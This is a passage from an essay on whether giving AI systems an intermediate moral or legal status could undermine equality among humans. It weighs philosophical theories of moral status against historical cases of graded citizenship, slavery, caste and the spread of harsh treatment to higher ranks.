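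Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, agrees with Agar that post-persons are possible but disputes that creating them would be wrong. *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status* (Douglas 2013) accepts that ordinary humans might lose some of their immunity to being permissibly harmed, but argues that the overall distribution of that immunity need not get worse. Ordinary humans could remain equal to one another after such a change, because they would all lose the same protection, but that equality would end if some of them had themselves enhanced and gained the higher status.

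David DeGrazia argues that anyone who accepts a threshold between animals and persons should accept another between persons and post-persons. He takes this as a reason to abandon levels of status. He tentatively prefers a view on which every being that can feel has the same status, and we should normally save a human before a dog because the human has more at stake. On this view, ordinary humans would never rank below post-persons. But Douglas points out that humans might fare no better in practice, since a post-person with more and stronger interests could still have the better claim to a hospital bed.

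Shelly Kagan instead grades status itself. On his view, as *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* summarises it, all sentient animals have moral status, but the degree depends on how sentient they are, so an elephant's interests count for more than the comparable interests of a lizard. He doesn't need to defend a threshold, but his view also has no obvious level at which equality begins. It would give humans slightly different ranks if applied to them without qualification. A defender could answer that the differences between people are too small or too hard to measure for any law to use, but this is only a practical safeguard, and better measurement would weaken it.

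Humans could also lose priority merely because another being might have higher status. In another case from *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status*, a rescuer can save either a human or a post-human whose status may be higher. If the rescuer saves the human, a being of higher status may die, whereas if the rescuer saves the post-human, the worst possibility is that the two had the same status. Other things being equal, the rescuer should therefore save the post-human. This reasoning is worse for humans than Schwitzgebel's percentages because it doesn't adjust for how unlikely the higher status is. A machine with even a 15% chance of outranking persons would be saved over a human in every one-to-one choice.

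Gray reverses the order by holding that moral status increases with vulnerability. Enhanced beings who could control their own pain and moods would be less vulnerable than we are, and so would rank below us. But vulnerability also varies among ordinary humans, so the same criterion seems to rank a robust, cheerful person below an anxious one.

### Equality without measurement

Another response is to reject step 2 and base equality on something that humans do not have in degrees, most obviously membership of the species. Bernard Williams argued that "it's a human being" is a genuine reason to favour someone, whereas "he's white" is not. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* suggests that it sounds like a reason to us only because we are human ourselves, and notes that "he's white" may sound just as compelling to a white supremacist. Arneson describes an alien that looks like green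 slime but turns out to be a rational agent, and it would be wrong to deny it respect because of its species. An AI system belongs to no species, so a rule that limited equality to ours would exclude it whatever it was like.

These cases count against requiring species membership for full status, but they leave open whether membership could be enough on its own. A law could give every human full status simply for being human, and decide about AI on other grounds. McMahan would object that this leaves something unexplained. Rahul Kumar holds that what we owe an individual depends on the life characteristic of its species, and McMahan asks in reply why the nature of most humans should determine how we treat a human who lacks it. The question is fair, but leaving it unanswered does not expose any human to ranking. The rule may be unfair to a chimpanzee or an AI system with the same abilities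 as a human whom the law protects, and the philosopher Will Kymlicka argues that this sort of human supremacism also harms humans.

Waldron's idea of one high rank for everybody avoids measuring capacities in another way. The Countess of Rutland was protected because of her rank, not because she had passed a test of judgement, and no one needs to pass such a test once everyone shares that rank. The idea explains what equal rank is like better than it explains why all humans should have it, and Waldron does not rely on it alone. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* counts his later work among the defences of a vague threshold.

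Dienstag bases equality on relationships such as friendship, family and citizenship, which people can enter only with the cooperation of others. He argues that AI systems cannot yet take part in them because they have no values of their own and so care about nothing. A future system would qualify if people could be "genuinely persuaded to form a transparent relationship with it", without being fooled. By contrast, he fears that genetically modified humans might leave these relationships and hold themselves apart from everyone else.

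No discovery about brains or genes could refute a political commitment of this kind, but people can withdraw it. People also take part to different degrees, and the man with dementia cannot manage the political participation that Dienstag emphasises. He would have to rely on his place in a family, or on other citizens being willing to keep counting him as one of them.

### Equality without feelings

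Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reject a reason many people would give for ranking AI lower, which is that it feels nothing. They rely on Rawls's two capacities, for a sense of justice and for a conception of the good. In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls made these capacities necessary and sufficient for being a full and equal member of society in questions of justice. They make fair cooperation possible. A being with a sense of justice can offer others terms that they could reasonably accept, and a being with a conception of the good has aims that those terms might help or frustrate. A machine that reliably offered such terms and had such aims could cooperate fairly whether or not it had any experiences.

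Some may object that such a machine would not really understand justice because real understanding requires consciousness. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar ask what consciousness would add to cooperation. They imagine humans and machines that have worked together under fair rules and produced a surplus. The humans then refuse to share it until the machines can prove that they have experiences: "you may put in but you cannot take out." One could not justify these terms to a partner.

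Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also imagine giving the machine a tiny amount of sentience, about as much as a shrimp has. If personhood required only some sentience, this small change would raise the machine's standing from that of a chair to that of a citizen. Requiring more sentience brings back the problem of ranking humans. People with partial anhedonia feel pleasure and distress only faintly, so they would count for less than other people if persons were graded by sentience. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar call this result "ghastly".

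If they are right, an AI system with both capacities would not belong in an intermediate tier. Its rights might still differ from ours, because it is unclear how many votes a mind that can split and merge should get.

Humans below Rawls's threshold remain a problem here. He postponed a full discussion of people who lack the two capacities, and Howells-Whitaker and Lazar acknowledge that critics such as Eva Kittay and Martha Nussbaum have found his treatment inadequate. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar insist that nobody should have to pass a test to have moral standing, yet they also recommend that researchers work harder on measuring how close AI systems are to having the two capacities. Those measures might not work on humans, but if they did, people could be given real scores like the imagined ones for the judge and the cleaner.

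### Which criteria put humans at risk?

Ranking minds by a trait such as intelligence or degree of sentience threatens the equal status of the most people, because it gives a reason to rank almost any two humans. Credence-weighted rights, which scale a being's rights to the probability that it is a person, seem safer because they do not depend on how intelligent the being is. But they would still raise the question of what percentage applies to humans whose personhood philosophers dispute, such as people in a persistent vegetative state.

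A single threshold protects most humans but exposes those near or below it. Salib and Goldstein base their case for commercial rights on the ability to bargain. That is a harmless reason for letting the translator sign contracts, but it would be alarming if a legislature used it to decide who gets basic protection, because humans with little ability to bargain would be similarly exposed. Arneson notes that in a morality built on mutual advantage, beings who have little to offer or threaten receive little or no consideration.

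Some criteria for legal status do not rank humans. Partial legal capacity depends on what a task requires, and Tennessee's ban depends on what kind of thing a system is. The ban does not lower any human's status, but it would still exclude an AI system that had every quality that makes humans matter.

Humans would be safest if the law gave all of them full status unconditionally and applied tests of capacity only to AI. Even then, the legislature's stated reasons would matter. If a statute limited the translator's rights because the translator understands too little, a lawyer could quote that reason in a case about the man with dementia. The statute would avoid this problem if it limited those rights because a company can make thousands of copies of the translator, since that reason does not apply to any human.

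## Has a lower class ever made the people above it more equal?

The hope that a lower tier of machines would strengthen equality among humans resembles an argument that defenders of slavery made about race. In an 1848 Senate speech, John C. Calhoun of South Carolina said that Southern society was divided into white and black rather than rich and poor, and that poor whites belonged to the upper class along with the rich.

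Calhoun owned slaves and had an interest in making this claim, but it could still be true. A society that wants cheap, hard labour has to get it from somebody. If outsiders supply it, the rich have less need to bind their own poor to such work, and less to fear from letting them vote. The poor gain a rank that they share with the rich and do not want to lose. Rich and poor may then defend each other's standing, and their equality would last because there is a class below them.

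### Virginia's poor freemen

Edmund Morgan gave the best-known account of this process in *American Slavery, American Freedom* (1975). English settlers in Virginia planted tobacco from the 1610s and brought over poor young men from England to work it. These indentured servants owed a master several years of labour in return for their passage. At first many died before their terms ended. After mid-century, more survived to go free, but big planters had taken the best land. The freed servants rented land or moved to the frontier, where they fought the Native people who lived there. They had guns, most were single, and many were in debt. In 1670 the colony's assembly took the vote away from freemen who had neither land nor a household.

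In 1676 many of them joined a rebellion led by Nathaniel Bacon, a wealthy newcomer. Bacon raised volunteers to attack Native people, then turned his force against the governor and burned the capital, Jamestown. A band of about eighty black men and twenty English servants was among the last rebels to surrender.

Over the following decades planters bought enslaved Africans instead of servants. Morgan thinks they did this for economic reasons, not to prevent another rising. A slave cost more than a servant but worked for life, which became the better bargain once people lived longer, and fewer English servants were coming. The change still had a political effect, because slaves rarely became free and so the colony stopped adding to its population of angry young freemen.

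Virginia's assembly gave poor whites privileges that separated them from slaves. In 1705 it barred masters from whipping a white Christian servant naked without a magistrate's order. It required masters to give each male servant who finished his term corn, money and a musket. It also ordered parishes to seize livestock that belonged to slaves and sell it for the benefit of the poor.

In the last step of Morgan's argument, small farmers did better, and the great planters courted their votes. The two groups came to see themselves as equals with common interests. By the Revolution, Virginia's leaders could praise equality with less fear than English gentlemen could, because most of the colony's poorest workers were slaves and had no part in politics.

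A reviewer in the New York Review of Books called Morgan's book the greatest contribution of the 1970s so far to the history of slavery, but thought its last chapter was the weakest and needed more evidence. Theodore Allen, in *Slavery, Racism, and Democracy*, read Morgan as rallying historians against colleagues who put racial oppression at the centre of the American story. Allen later argued, in *The Invention of the White Race*, that Virginia's rulers deliberately promoted a white identity to control their labourers, and that poor whites gained little beyond the identity itself.

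Part of the change can be explained without solidarity. Free men became more equal partly because planters imported fewer poor English people, so fewer white Virginians were poor.

Evidence from Vermont and Barbados also weakens the link between slavery and white equality, because such equality could grow without a large enslaved class and was not guaranteed by one. Vermont's constitution of 1777 banned adult slavery and let men vote without owning property, while Virginia kept a property requirement until 1851. On Barbados, where slaves outnumbered whites well before 1700, a few sugar planters owned most of the good land and many poor whites left.

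### Democracy for the master race

The sociologist Pierre van den Berghe called societies of this type *Herrenvolk* democracies, from the German for "master race". He defined them, as quoted in the Milwaukee Independent, as "democratic for the master race but tyrannical for subordinate groups". On this view, equality within the dominant group depends on excluding the others, so the exclusion is not an oversight that a more consistent democrat would correct.

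*'Herrenvolk' Democracy and Egalitarianism in South Africa and the U.S. South* (Vickery, 1974) compares the two standard examples. European settlers took their ideas of equality from the Enlightenment, which one could read as granting equality to all men or only to certain categories of them. A society could then keep its egalitarian language by defining some people as outsiders. Vickery cites the political scientist Louis Hartz, who attributed the South's solidarity partly to "a democratic spirit enhanced by the slavery on which it rested".

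People valued the line between the groups for its own sake. In the 1830s thousands of Dutch-speaking settlers left the British-ruled Cape Colony in the Great Trek. Vickery quotes a leader's sister, who said that the settlers were driven out less by the freeing of the slaves than by "their being placed on an equal footing with Christians".

Van den Berghe's term fits both societies, but it describes a combination. It does not establish that the tyranny produced the democracy.

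### Athens and its resident foreigners

Ancient Athens offers better evidence that it could. The historian Moses Finley wrote of "the advance, hand in hand, of freedom and slavery" in Greece, and *Ancient Slavery and Modern Ideology*, in the London Review of Books, reports his view that citizens and slaves emerged in a single historical movement. Early in the sixth century BCE, the lawgiver Solon stopped creditors from enslaving Athenians for debt. On Finley's account, landowners who could no longer bind their neighbours bought foreigners instead.

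By the fifth century poor male citizens voted in the assembly beside rich ones, and a lottery filled the city's Council without regard to wealth, although some offices still required property. The metics, who ranked below citizens, were free but could not vote or own land. *A Metic was a Metic* explains that freed slaves, and any immigrant who stayed longer than about a month, had to register a citizen as sponsor and pay a special tax. The philosopher Michael Walzer has used the metics as a warning about modern guest workers.

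Vagios (2018), in *The Citizenship Debates, Lysias, and the Metics in Athens*, puts the tax on metics at twelve drachmas a year for a man and six for a woman. The sum was probably not high, but it was a tax on the person instead of on property or income, and the city could sell metics into slavery if they failed to pay. A court could sentence the murderer of a citizen to death, but the murderer of a metic only to exile. A metic's sponsor had a mostly symbolic role, somewhat like that of a master over a slave, which gave even an ordinary citizen a higher status than the richest metic.

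This evidence fits the claim that a lower class unites the people above it, but rich Athenians twice tried to take political rights away from poor citizens, even though slaves and metics (resident foreigners) ranked below both groups throughout. In 411 BCE, oligarchs planned to reserve citizenship for the 5,000 richest men. In 404, after defeating Athens, Sparta installed a government of thirty men, who extended political rights to only 3,000.

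Members of the lower classes then helped restore equality among the citizens. Lysias, a metic who wrote speeches for the courts, gave the democratic exiles 2,000 drachmas and 200 shields. According to *Thrasybulus and the Democratic Resistance*, foreigners and slaves also fought in the exiles' army, and light troops with slings and javelins secured victory in its decisive battle.

When the democrats returned to Athens in 403 BC, Phormisius proposed limiting citizenship to landowners, which would have excluded almost five thousand Athenians. The assembly rejected his proposal. Thrasybulus, the exiles' general, proposed giving citizenship to everyone who had fought for the democracy, including slaves. The assembly approved this, according to Vagios, but a rival named Archinus challenged the decree on procedural grounds and had it cancelled. Athens went back to requiring citizens to have two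 citizen parents.

Two years later the city rewarded some of the foreigners. Those who joined the revolt early seem to have received citizenship, while later recruits got equal taxation and the right to marry Athenians. The decree survives only in fragments, and according to Livius' *Citizenship for the liberators of Athens*, it is unclear which metics qualified.

*Thrasybulus and the Democratic Resistance* finds two ideas of democracy in this dispute. In one, citizens were all the more equal because their power rested on dominating women, metics and slaves. In the other, giving political rights to poor men was a step towards ending such domination. Athens chose the first, and its poor citizens kept their votes for about eighty years, until a Macedonian conqueror imposed a property requirement. Equality among citizens was stable for those decades, but it might also have been stable if the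 fighters from Piraeus had become citizens.

### When each rank has another beneath it

A hierarchy can also last without making anyone equal, as the Indian jurist B. R. Ambedkar explains in *The Hindu and His Belief in Caste*, a chapter published after his death. Ambedkar was born into an untouchable caste and later led the drafting of India's constitution. He argues that a society with only a high class and a low one is weak, because everyone in the low class has the same grievance and can unite against the hierarchy.

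Ambedkar describes caste as a system of graded inequality. Brahmins rank highest, followed by Kshatriyas, Vaishyas and Shudras, with the untouchables at the bottom. Members of each rank resent those above them, but everyone except the untouchables has some privilege to protect, so they will not join forces with those below for fear that those below will rise to their level.

Ambedkar's clearest illustration is a marriage rule, described in a passage that appears in Velivada's *Caste and Graded Inequality*. Brahmin men could marry women from the three classes below, but would not let their own women marry down. Kshatriyas resented this, but they could marry women from the two classes below them, and if they helped to abolish the rule, Vaishyas and Shudras would claim the right to marry Kshatriya women. Kshatriyas would gain equality with Brahmins but lose their superiority over the classes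 below them. Ambedkar calls the arrangement "a share in the spoils".

This is a theory of why hierarchy survives, and it gives no reason to expect equality within it. The Shudra who looks down on an untouchable still ranks below three other classes. Ambedkar says that untouchability flatters humble Hindus, his "small men", by giving them a class to look down on, and Calhoun's poor white presumably felt the same pride. But the whites shared a common rank while the Hindus remained divided into many, so this pride alone cannot make people equal.

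People in the middle may also lose the rights they have. South African law classed people of mixed descent as "Coloured", between whites and Africans, and some of them could vote. Vickery notes that the politician J. B. M. Hertzog regarded them as allies against Africans and proposed extending their vote to more provinces. The extension never happened, and after 1948 the government took away the vote they had.

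An intermediate status for AI would add a class of this kind. If Ambedkar's reasoning applied to machines, an AI translator with its own bank account might prefer that simpler systems remain property.

### Sparta's shrinking Equals

Sparta should be the best case for the claim, since its full citizens called themselves the *homoioi*, or Equals. Helots, an unfree people who greatly outnumbered them, worked their land. The *perioikoi*, who were free but had no political rights, lived in the surrounding towns. Citizens were all supposed to live the same austere life, eating in common messes to which each contributed a fixed share of food.

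The equality was thinner than the name suggests. *Collections* (2019), an essay series on Spartan history, calls the common way of life a mirage, because rich and poor citizens lived very differently even in the classical period. More seriously, a man who could not pay his mess contribution lost his full citizenship. Kulesza (2002), in *Spartańska oliganthropia*, brings together the numbers that ancient writers imply:

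| Date | Full citizens | Share of the 480 BCE number |
|---|---|---|
| 480 BCE | 8,000 | 100% |
| 420s BCE | about 3,500 | 44% |
| 390s BCE | 2,500 | 31% |
| late 370s BCE | about 1,500 | 19% |
| Aristotle's time, later in the fourth century | under 1,000 | under 13% |
| mid-third century BCE | 700 | 9% |

Deaths in war and low birth rates account for some of this fall. Stephen Hodkinson, in *Property and Wealth in Classical Sparta*, puts much of the blame on inheritance rules that let a few families accumulate land, leaving others too poor to pay their dues. The men who dropped out became *hypomeiones*, or Inferiors, a new rank between the Equals and the helots. Contemporaries could see the decline, but *Collections* stresses that the government never responded effectively. The historian Buckley adds that the Spartans promoted an image of an unchanging, orderly state to hide the unrest the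 decline caused.

Around 399 BCE an Inferior named Cinadon planned a revolt. Engelsberg Ideas' *Sparta's Self-inflicted Wound* retells how he took a friend to the market and asked him to count the Equals, and the friend found 40 in a crowd of about 4,000. Cinadon told him that helots, *perioikoi* and Inferiors all hated the Equals enough to eat them raw. This was the kind of alliance among lower ranks that Ambedkar thought impossible, but an informer betrayed the plot before the alliance could be tested.

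Sparta preserved equality among its citizens by taking full citizenship away from men who could no longer contribute their share to the common meals. Phormisius's proposal would have excluded poorer citizens in Athens too. But Athenian citizenship depended on having two Athenian parents, and white status in Virginia also depended on descent, so men who lost their farms kept their status.

### Extra seats for slaveholding states

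A lower class can also make those above it less equal by giving some of them more power. The United States Constitution did this through the three-fifths clause. It allotted each state's seats in the House of Representatives according to its free population plus three-fifths of its slaves, who could not vote. After the census of 1790 Congress gave each state one seat for every 33,000 people on this count and dropped the fractions. Virginia and Pennsylvania had free populations of similar size:

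| | Virginia | Pennsylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Free people | 454,983 | 430,636 |
| Slaves | 292,627 | 3,737 |
| Three-fifths of slaves | 175,576 | 2,242 |
| Total for apportionment | 630,559 | 432,878 |
| Divided by 33,000 | 19.1 | 13.1 |
| Seats | 19 | 13 |
| Seats if only free people counted | 13 | 13 |

Counting three-fifths of its slaves gave Virginia six extra seats in the House. The state had one representative for about every 24,000 free people, while Pennsylvania had one for about every 33,000. Maryland, Virginia, Kentucky, the Carolinas and Georgia together held 47 of the 105 seats, 14 more than they would have had if only free people were counted. Counting slaves in full would have widened the gap, which is why delegates from the Deep South had asked for it.

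The same numbers affected the presidency, because each state has as many electors as it has members of Congress. Garry Wills argues in *"Negro President"* (2003) that the additional electors won Thomas Jefferson the 1800 election, which he took by 73 votes to 65. The Constitution thus gave slave owners extra political power, and owners of AI systems could gain a similar advantage if their machines ever counted towards representation.

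White Virginians were not equal to one another either. The slaveholding counties in the east long kept more seats in the state legislature than their white population justified, despite protests from the west.

### What poor whites received

By 1860 only about a quarter of white families in the slave states owned slaves, so historians have long asked why so many of the others supported slavery. Stephanie McCurry's *Masters of Small Worlds* (1995), a study of the South Carolina coast, finds that small farmers, like planters, were masters of households, with legal authority over wives, children and any slaves they had. The farmers defended that authority as their own, although the planters held far more wealth and most of the political power.

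Keri Leigh Merritt is more doubtful that the poorest whites gained much from slavery. In *Masterless Men* (2017) she estimates that about a third of whites in the Deep South owned neither land nor slaves. Employers could hire slaves from their owners, which held down white labourers' wages and left many without steady work. Slaveholding legislators also had little interest in paying for public schools.

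W. E. B. Du Bois explained in *Black Reconstruction in America* (1935) why low wages did not break the alliance, though he was writing about the decades after emancipation. White workers earned little, but they received what he called a public and psychological wage. Officials treated them courteously, public places admitted them, and the police came from their ranks. He thought this was why white workers did not unite with black workers to raise the pay of both, which is the same choice Ambedkar's Kshatriya made about marriage.

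The solidarity had the most substance where it gave poor members rights they could enforce, such as the Athenian's protection from debt slavery or the white servant's protection from whipping. Few women benefited, and men gained more standing in court and at elections than they gained in wages or land. The arrangement deprived slaves of their freedom, and it seems to have left the poorest whites worse off in some ways too.

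Slavery helped to calm Virginia partly because slaves took the place of English servants who then never came to the colony. A lower tier of AI systems would lack this calming effect, because a human translator who loses work to an AI agent still lives in the same society and still has to pay rent.

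## When has treatment meant for a lower class spread to those above it?

Virginia's white servants could count on protection from whipping only while the law distinguished them from slaves. Some opponents of slavery doubted that such a distinction could last. Lincoln, in his *House Divided Speech* of June 1858, predicted that the United States would not stay half slave and half free but would "become all one thing, or all the other."

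Lincoln thought the Supreme Court might spread slavery to the free states. In the Dred Scott case of 1857, the Court had held that neither Congress nor a territorial legislature could keep slavery out of a territory, but it had not decided whether a state could ban slavery within its own borders. Lincoln expected a second ruling that states could not, which would make Illinois a slave state. Such a ruling would stand only if northern voters tolerated it. Lincoln accused his rival Stephen Douglas of teaching them to tolerate it by saying he did not care whether settlers voted for or against slavery.

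Lincoln's fear that slavery would spread to the free states was reasonable. New York's highest court ruled in 1860 that eight slaves had become free when their Virginian owners brought them through New York City, and the case might have given the Supreme Court a chance to extend slavery if the Civil War had not begun first. But Douglas replied to Lincoln that the country had been divided since its founding and could remain so. The division had lasted for decades, and it ended because the slave states seceded and lost a war. This history does not show that a divided status is inherently unstable. Lincoln was also describing the spread of slavery to new places, where white residents would have stayed free.

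An intermediate status for AI could cross state lines in a similar way. American states normally let companies from other states do business there, so if Delaware passes its draft law, an AI-run company might one day operate in Tennessee, whose legislature has refused to count AI as a person. This would not be downward spread, which requires treatment to pass from one class of people to another.

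### Slave punishments for free Romans

The best evidence that treatment meant for a lower class can spread to those above it comes from Rome. Under the Republic, magistrates regularly used crucifixion, burning and wild beasts only against slaves and deserters (Garnsey 1968, *Why Penalties Become Harsher*). They could not lawfully beat a citizen, and with few exceptions they tortured only slaves for evidence.

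Under the emperors, judges began to use these methods on free people of low rank. By about 200 CE the law distinguished *honestiores*, the more honourable, from *humiliores*, the humbler. Senators, wealthy equestrians and town councillors belonged to the first group, and veterans shared some of their exemptions. Most other free people, including citizens, belonged to the second. For the same serious crime, a councillor might be exiled while a labourer might be sent to the mines for life, where he was branded, chained and little better than a slave in law. Judges sometimes made mistakes, and the emperor Severus Alexander had to confirm to a man named Demetrianus that his mother should not have been sent to the mines if she was a councillor's daughter.

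Roman lawyers noticed that punishments meant for slaves had spread to free people of low rank. Callistratus wrote that burning alive was mostly a punishment for slaves, but that people of low rank suffered it too. A younger lawyer, Macer, wrote that courts punished slaves on the model of the *humiliores*, the free lower class, though one would expect the reverse. Few other cases have such direct evidence that a penalty began with slaves and then reached free people. The main doubt is whether poor citizens ever enjoyed as much leniency under the Republic as senators did, since all the surviving evidence of it concerns senators.

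In 212 the emperor Caracalla gave citizenship to nearly all free inhabitants of the Roman Empire, but the grant came too late to explain why citizenship lost its value and rank took its place. Garnsey dates the humble citizen's loss of standing to the first century. MacMullen (1986), in *Judicial Savagery in the Roman Empire*, adds that people at the time of the grant showed little interest in it. Dilution may still have contributed, because citizenship had already been spreading for two centuries by 212.

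Historians disagree about the cause. Garnsey's explanation is mainly political. The old jury courts could impose only death, outlawry or a fine, whereas under a newer procedure a single judge ran the trial and could choose any penalty. Emperors came to see crime as an affront to their majesty, and they had few police, so they relied on frightening people. Garnsey adds that the ruling class felt less sympathy for the poor as society became more stratified.

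MacMullen replies that nobody has demonstrated any explanation, and he doubts that the evidence exists to show that judges were harsher than juries. He suggests that Roman governors abroad treated provincials much as they treated slaves at home, and eventually began to treat citizens the same way, though they spared people who shared their education, accent and manners.

On either account, slavery alone was not enough to bring this treatment to citizens, since Romans had owned slaves for centuries while citizens kept their protection. Slavery supplied the punishments, and officials used them on poor citizens once they had the discretion to do so and no longer saw those citizens as people like themselves.

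The *honestiores* eventually lost some of their protection too. In 316 Constantine allowed the torture of town councillors in forgery cases, and later in the century the orator Libanius described a councillor of Antioch, Kyriakos, covered in blood after more than 250 lashes. MacMullen counts about sixteen capital crimes before 200 and more than sixty by the end of Constantine's reign. Emperors still generally tried to keep councillors exempt from beating, though inconsistently.

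### When the ranks disappear

The legal historian James Whitman argues in *Harsh Justice* (2003) that, in abolishing ranks, France and Germany extended to everyone the treatment once reserved for aristocrats, while the United States extended the treatment once given to people of the lowest rank. Kleinfeld's *Two Cultures of Punishment* quotes Whitman's term for the European change, "a leveling-up".

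Whitman's evidence is strongest on daily life in prison. *Harsh Justice*, a review by the legal scholar Carol Steiker in Boston Review, summarises it. French and German prisoners wear their own clothes and have some privacy, and guards address them as "Monsieur" or "Herr". German prisoners do real jobs with four weeks of paid holiday. Whitman traces these customs to the comfortable confinement of privileged prisoners, such as Voltaire in the Bastille and the debtors and journalists of nineteenth-century Paris. In the same century, Americans built penitentiaries where guards flogged and branded inmates.

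Steiker accepts this account of prison conditions but doubts that it explains how many people America imprisons or executes. Both numbers rose steeply only after 1970. In the 1830s Tocqueville thought no country had milder criminal justice than the United States, and several American states abolished the death penalty before any large European country did. Steiker favors a more recent explanation, in which crime rose, elected prosecutors and judges answered to angry voters, and many whites associated crime with poor black people in cities. New procedural rights also made trials more expensive, which encouraged legislatures to give prosecutors heavier sentences to bargain with.

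These objections limit Whitman's thesis to the style of punishment. Even on style, slavery may explain more than the absence of an aristocracy does. A reviewer in The Christian Century notes that Whitman sets race aside in his introduction but later calls Americans' identification of prisoners with slaves "of central import". A review on Jotwell, a website about legal scholarship, makes a similar complaint about Kleinfeld, who argues that Americans believe in a "democratic dignity" that people can forfeit by behaving as enemies of society.

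### Moving people down

In the American South after the Civil War, the link between prisoners and slaves was explicit. The Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery in 1865 "except as a punishment for crime". Southern states leased their prisoners to mines, railways and plantations, and used vagrancy laws to arrest freed slaves who had no job. In 1871 a Virginia court called a convict "the slave of the State". Unlike a slave owner, an employer who leased a prisoner lost little if the prisoner died. The historian David Oshinsky reports in *Worse Than Slavery* that 126 of Mississippi's 735 black state convicts died in 1882, compared with 2 of 83 white ones.

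By law, any citizen could incur this penalty. Most leased prisoners were black, so the system mainly lowered people whose legal status had only recently risen, but some white people were leased too. In December 1921, Florida officers arrested Martin Tabert, a young white man from North Dakota, for riding a train without a ticket. The county leased him to a lumber company, and he died after one of its overseers flogged him. Newspapers and North Dakota's legislature took up the case, and in 1923 Florida banned flogging and stopped counties from leasing prisoners, reforms that decades of black prisoners' deaths had not brought about. But Kentucky had leased out its mostly white prisoners as early as 1825, so leasing was not purely a successor to slavery.

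Until 2003, a British Home Secretary could take citizenship only from people who had acquired it by naturalisation or registration, and none had done so since 1973. Parliament then extended the power to people who were born British but had a second nationality. The law still required serious harm to the country's vital interests until 2006, when Parliament changed the test to whether the Home Secretary considers the removal "conducive to the public good". Home Secretaries used this ground against 14 people in 2016 and 104 in 2017.

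One of the people affected is Shamima Begum, who was born in London and went to Syria at fifteen to join Islamic State. The Home Secretary removed her citizenship in 2019, arguing that she was also Bangladeshi through her parents. Bangladesh's government denies this and has said it will not admit her. People born British with no other nationality cannot lose their citizenship in this way, so British citizens by birth now fall into two classes, depending largely on where their families came from. This is a clear case of treatment meant for a lower class spreading to people above it, though the law limits how far it can spread and few people have been affected.

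Kuwait's government has done the same on a far larger scale. Its 1959 law grades citizens by whether their ancestors had settled in the country before 1920 (Stockwood 2026, *Revised nationality legislation violates basic human rights requirements*, Gulf Centre for Human Rights). More than 90,000 stateless residents, the Bidoon, rank below all citizens. In 2024 the emir dissolved parliament, and the authorities began a campaign to revoke the citizenship of naturalised Kuwaitis. People learn from published lists that they have lost their citizenship, and they cannot challenge the decision in law. They receive temporary papers as stateless persons and have a year to find another nationality.

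Estimates of the total vary, partly because the government stopped regularly announcing figures in September 2025, according to IntelliNews' *Kuwait citizenship purge tops 50,000 as new decree tightens revocation rules*:

| Source | Date | People who lost citizenship |
|---|---|---|
| Al-Monitor | October 2026 | more than 50,000 |
| Newsroom Initiative, from the official gazette | 15 April 2026 | more than 71,059 |
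| Gulf Centre for Human Rights | September 2026 | about 70,000, or 250,000 to 300,000 with dependants |

The first figure comes from Al-Monitor's *Kuwait strips 415 more of citizenship as crackdown continues* (2026), and the second from the rights group ADHRB's *Kuwait's citizenship law overhaul amid mass revocations and growing human rights concerns* (2026). The National's *Kuwait revokes citizenship of more than 2,000 people in latest crackdown* (2026) puts the number of Kuwaiti citizens at about 1.5 million. If the estimate that includes dependants is right, the campaign has affected between a sixth and a fifth of them. The campaign has continued, and Arab Times' *Kuwait Revokes Citizenship of 33 Individuals* (2026) reported a further batch on 6 December.

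The government says it is correcting fraud, such as invented tribal ancestry. But at least 26,000 of the people affected are women who became citizens through marriage. The New Arab's *UN rights office 'concerned' as Kuwaitis lose citizenship* reports that the UN's human rights office is especially concerned about people who had given up an earlier nationality. Stockwood finds that the campaign has also reached activists, former members of parliament and some citizens by origin. Kuwait's rulers already had a lower grade of citizen, whose status they treated as a revocable grant, and a stateless class to which they could move people. With parliament dissolved, there was little to stop them from taking citizenship from more people.

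In the United States, President Trump's order of 20 January 2025 would have denied citizenship at birth to children born in the country if their mother was there unlawfully or only temporarily and their father was neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. Several federal courts blocked the order, and the Supreme Court held it invalid on 30 June 2026. Chief Justice Roberts ruled that such children "are citizens at birth" (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court strikes down Trump's birthright citizenship executive order in landmark decision*).

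The majority's reasoning in 2026 goes back to Dred Scott, the decision Lincoln had complained about. It also held that black Americans descended from slaves could not be citizens, and the Fourteenth Amendment overruled it in 1868. The majority found that the amendment's framers had wanted to put citizenship beyond the power of legislatures. Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Barbara* (2026) explains that six justices found the order unlawful, but only five relied on the Constitution. Justice Kavanaugh relied only on a statute, which he thought Congress could change. If one more justice had agreed with him about the Constitution, Congress could have created a class of American-born children without citizenship.

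### Proving which class you belong to

A lower legal status can burden people who never hold it, because officials have to check who does. Roman slaves often looked like anyone else, and kidnappers sold free people into slavery. Evans Grubbs, in *Between Slavery and Freedom*, quotes the lawyer Papinian: "We frequently buy free men in ignorance."

American slaveholders used skin colour to decide who had to prove their freedom. In *Hudgins v. Wright* (1806), Virginia's highest court held that judges should presume that people who looked black were slaves and people who looked white were free. A 1793 Virginia law already required free black residents to register and carry a certificate. Papers did not always protect free black people. Solomon Northup, a free New Yorker, had obtained his before kidnappers seized him in Washington in 1841, and he spent twelve years as a slave. Under the Fugitive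 Slave Act of 1850, an alleged runaway could not testify, and the federal commissioner who heard the case earned ten dollars for handing him over but five for releasing him. These practices hardly affected whites, because their appearance served as proof that they were free.

The Windrush scandal followed a similar pattern, though it did not involve slavery. Many people who moved to Britain from the Caribbean before 1973 had a legal right to stay for life, and some were citizens, but the government had given them no papers to prove it. In 2014 and 2016 Parliament introduced or tightened immigration checks by landlords, banks and employers. People who had lived in Britain for half a century lost jobs, homes and medical care because they could not document each year of residence. Paulette Wilson, who had arrived at age ten, spent a week in a detention centre in 2017. The Home Office later found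 that it had removed or deported at least 83 people who had a right to be in Britain.

Landlords also turned away citizens. In 2019 the High Court found that the checks led some landlords to avoid ethnic-minority British applicants without passports. A year later the Court of Appeal agreed that this discrimination occurred but ruled it justified. Parliament had aimed the checks at unlawful migrants and applied them to everyone, but the burden fell mainly on citizens who resembled the people it wanted to exclude.

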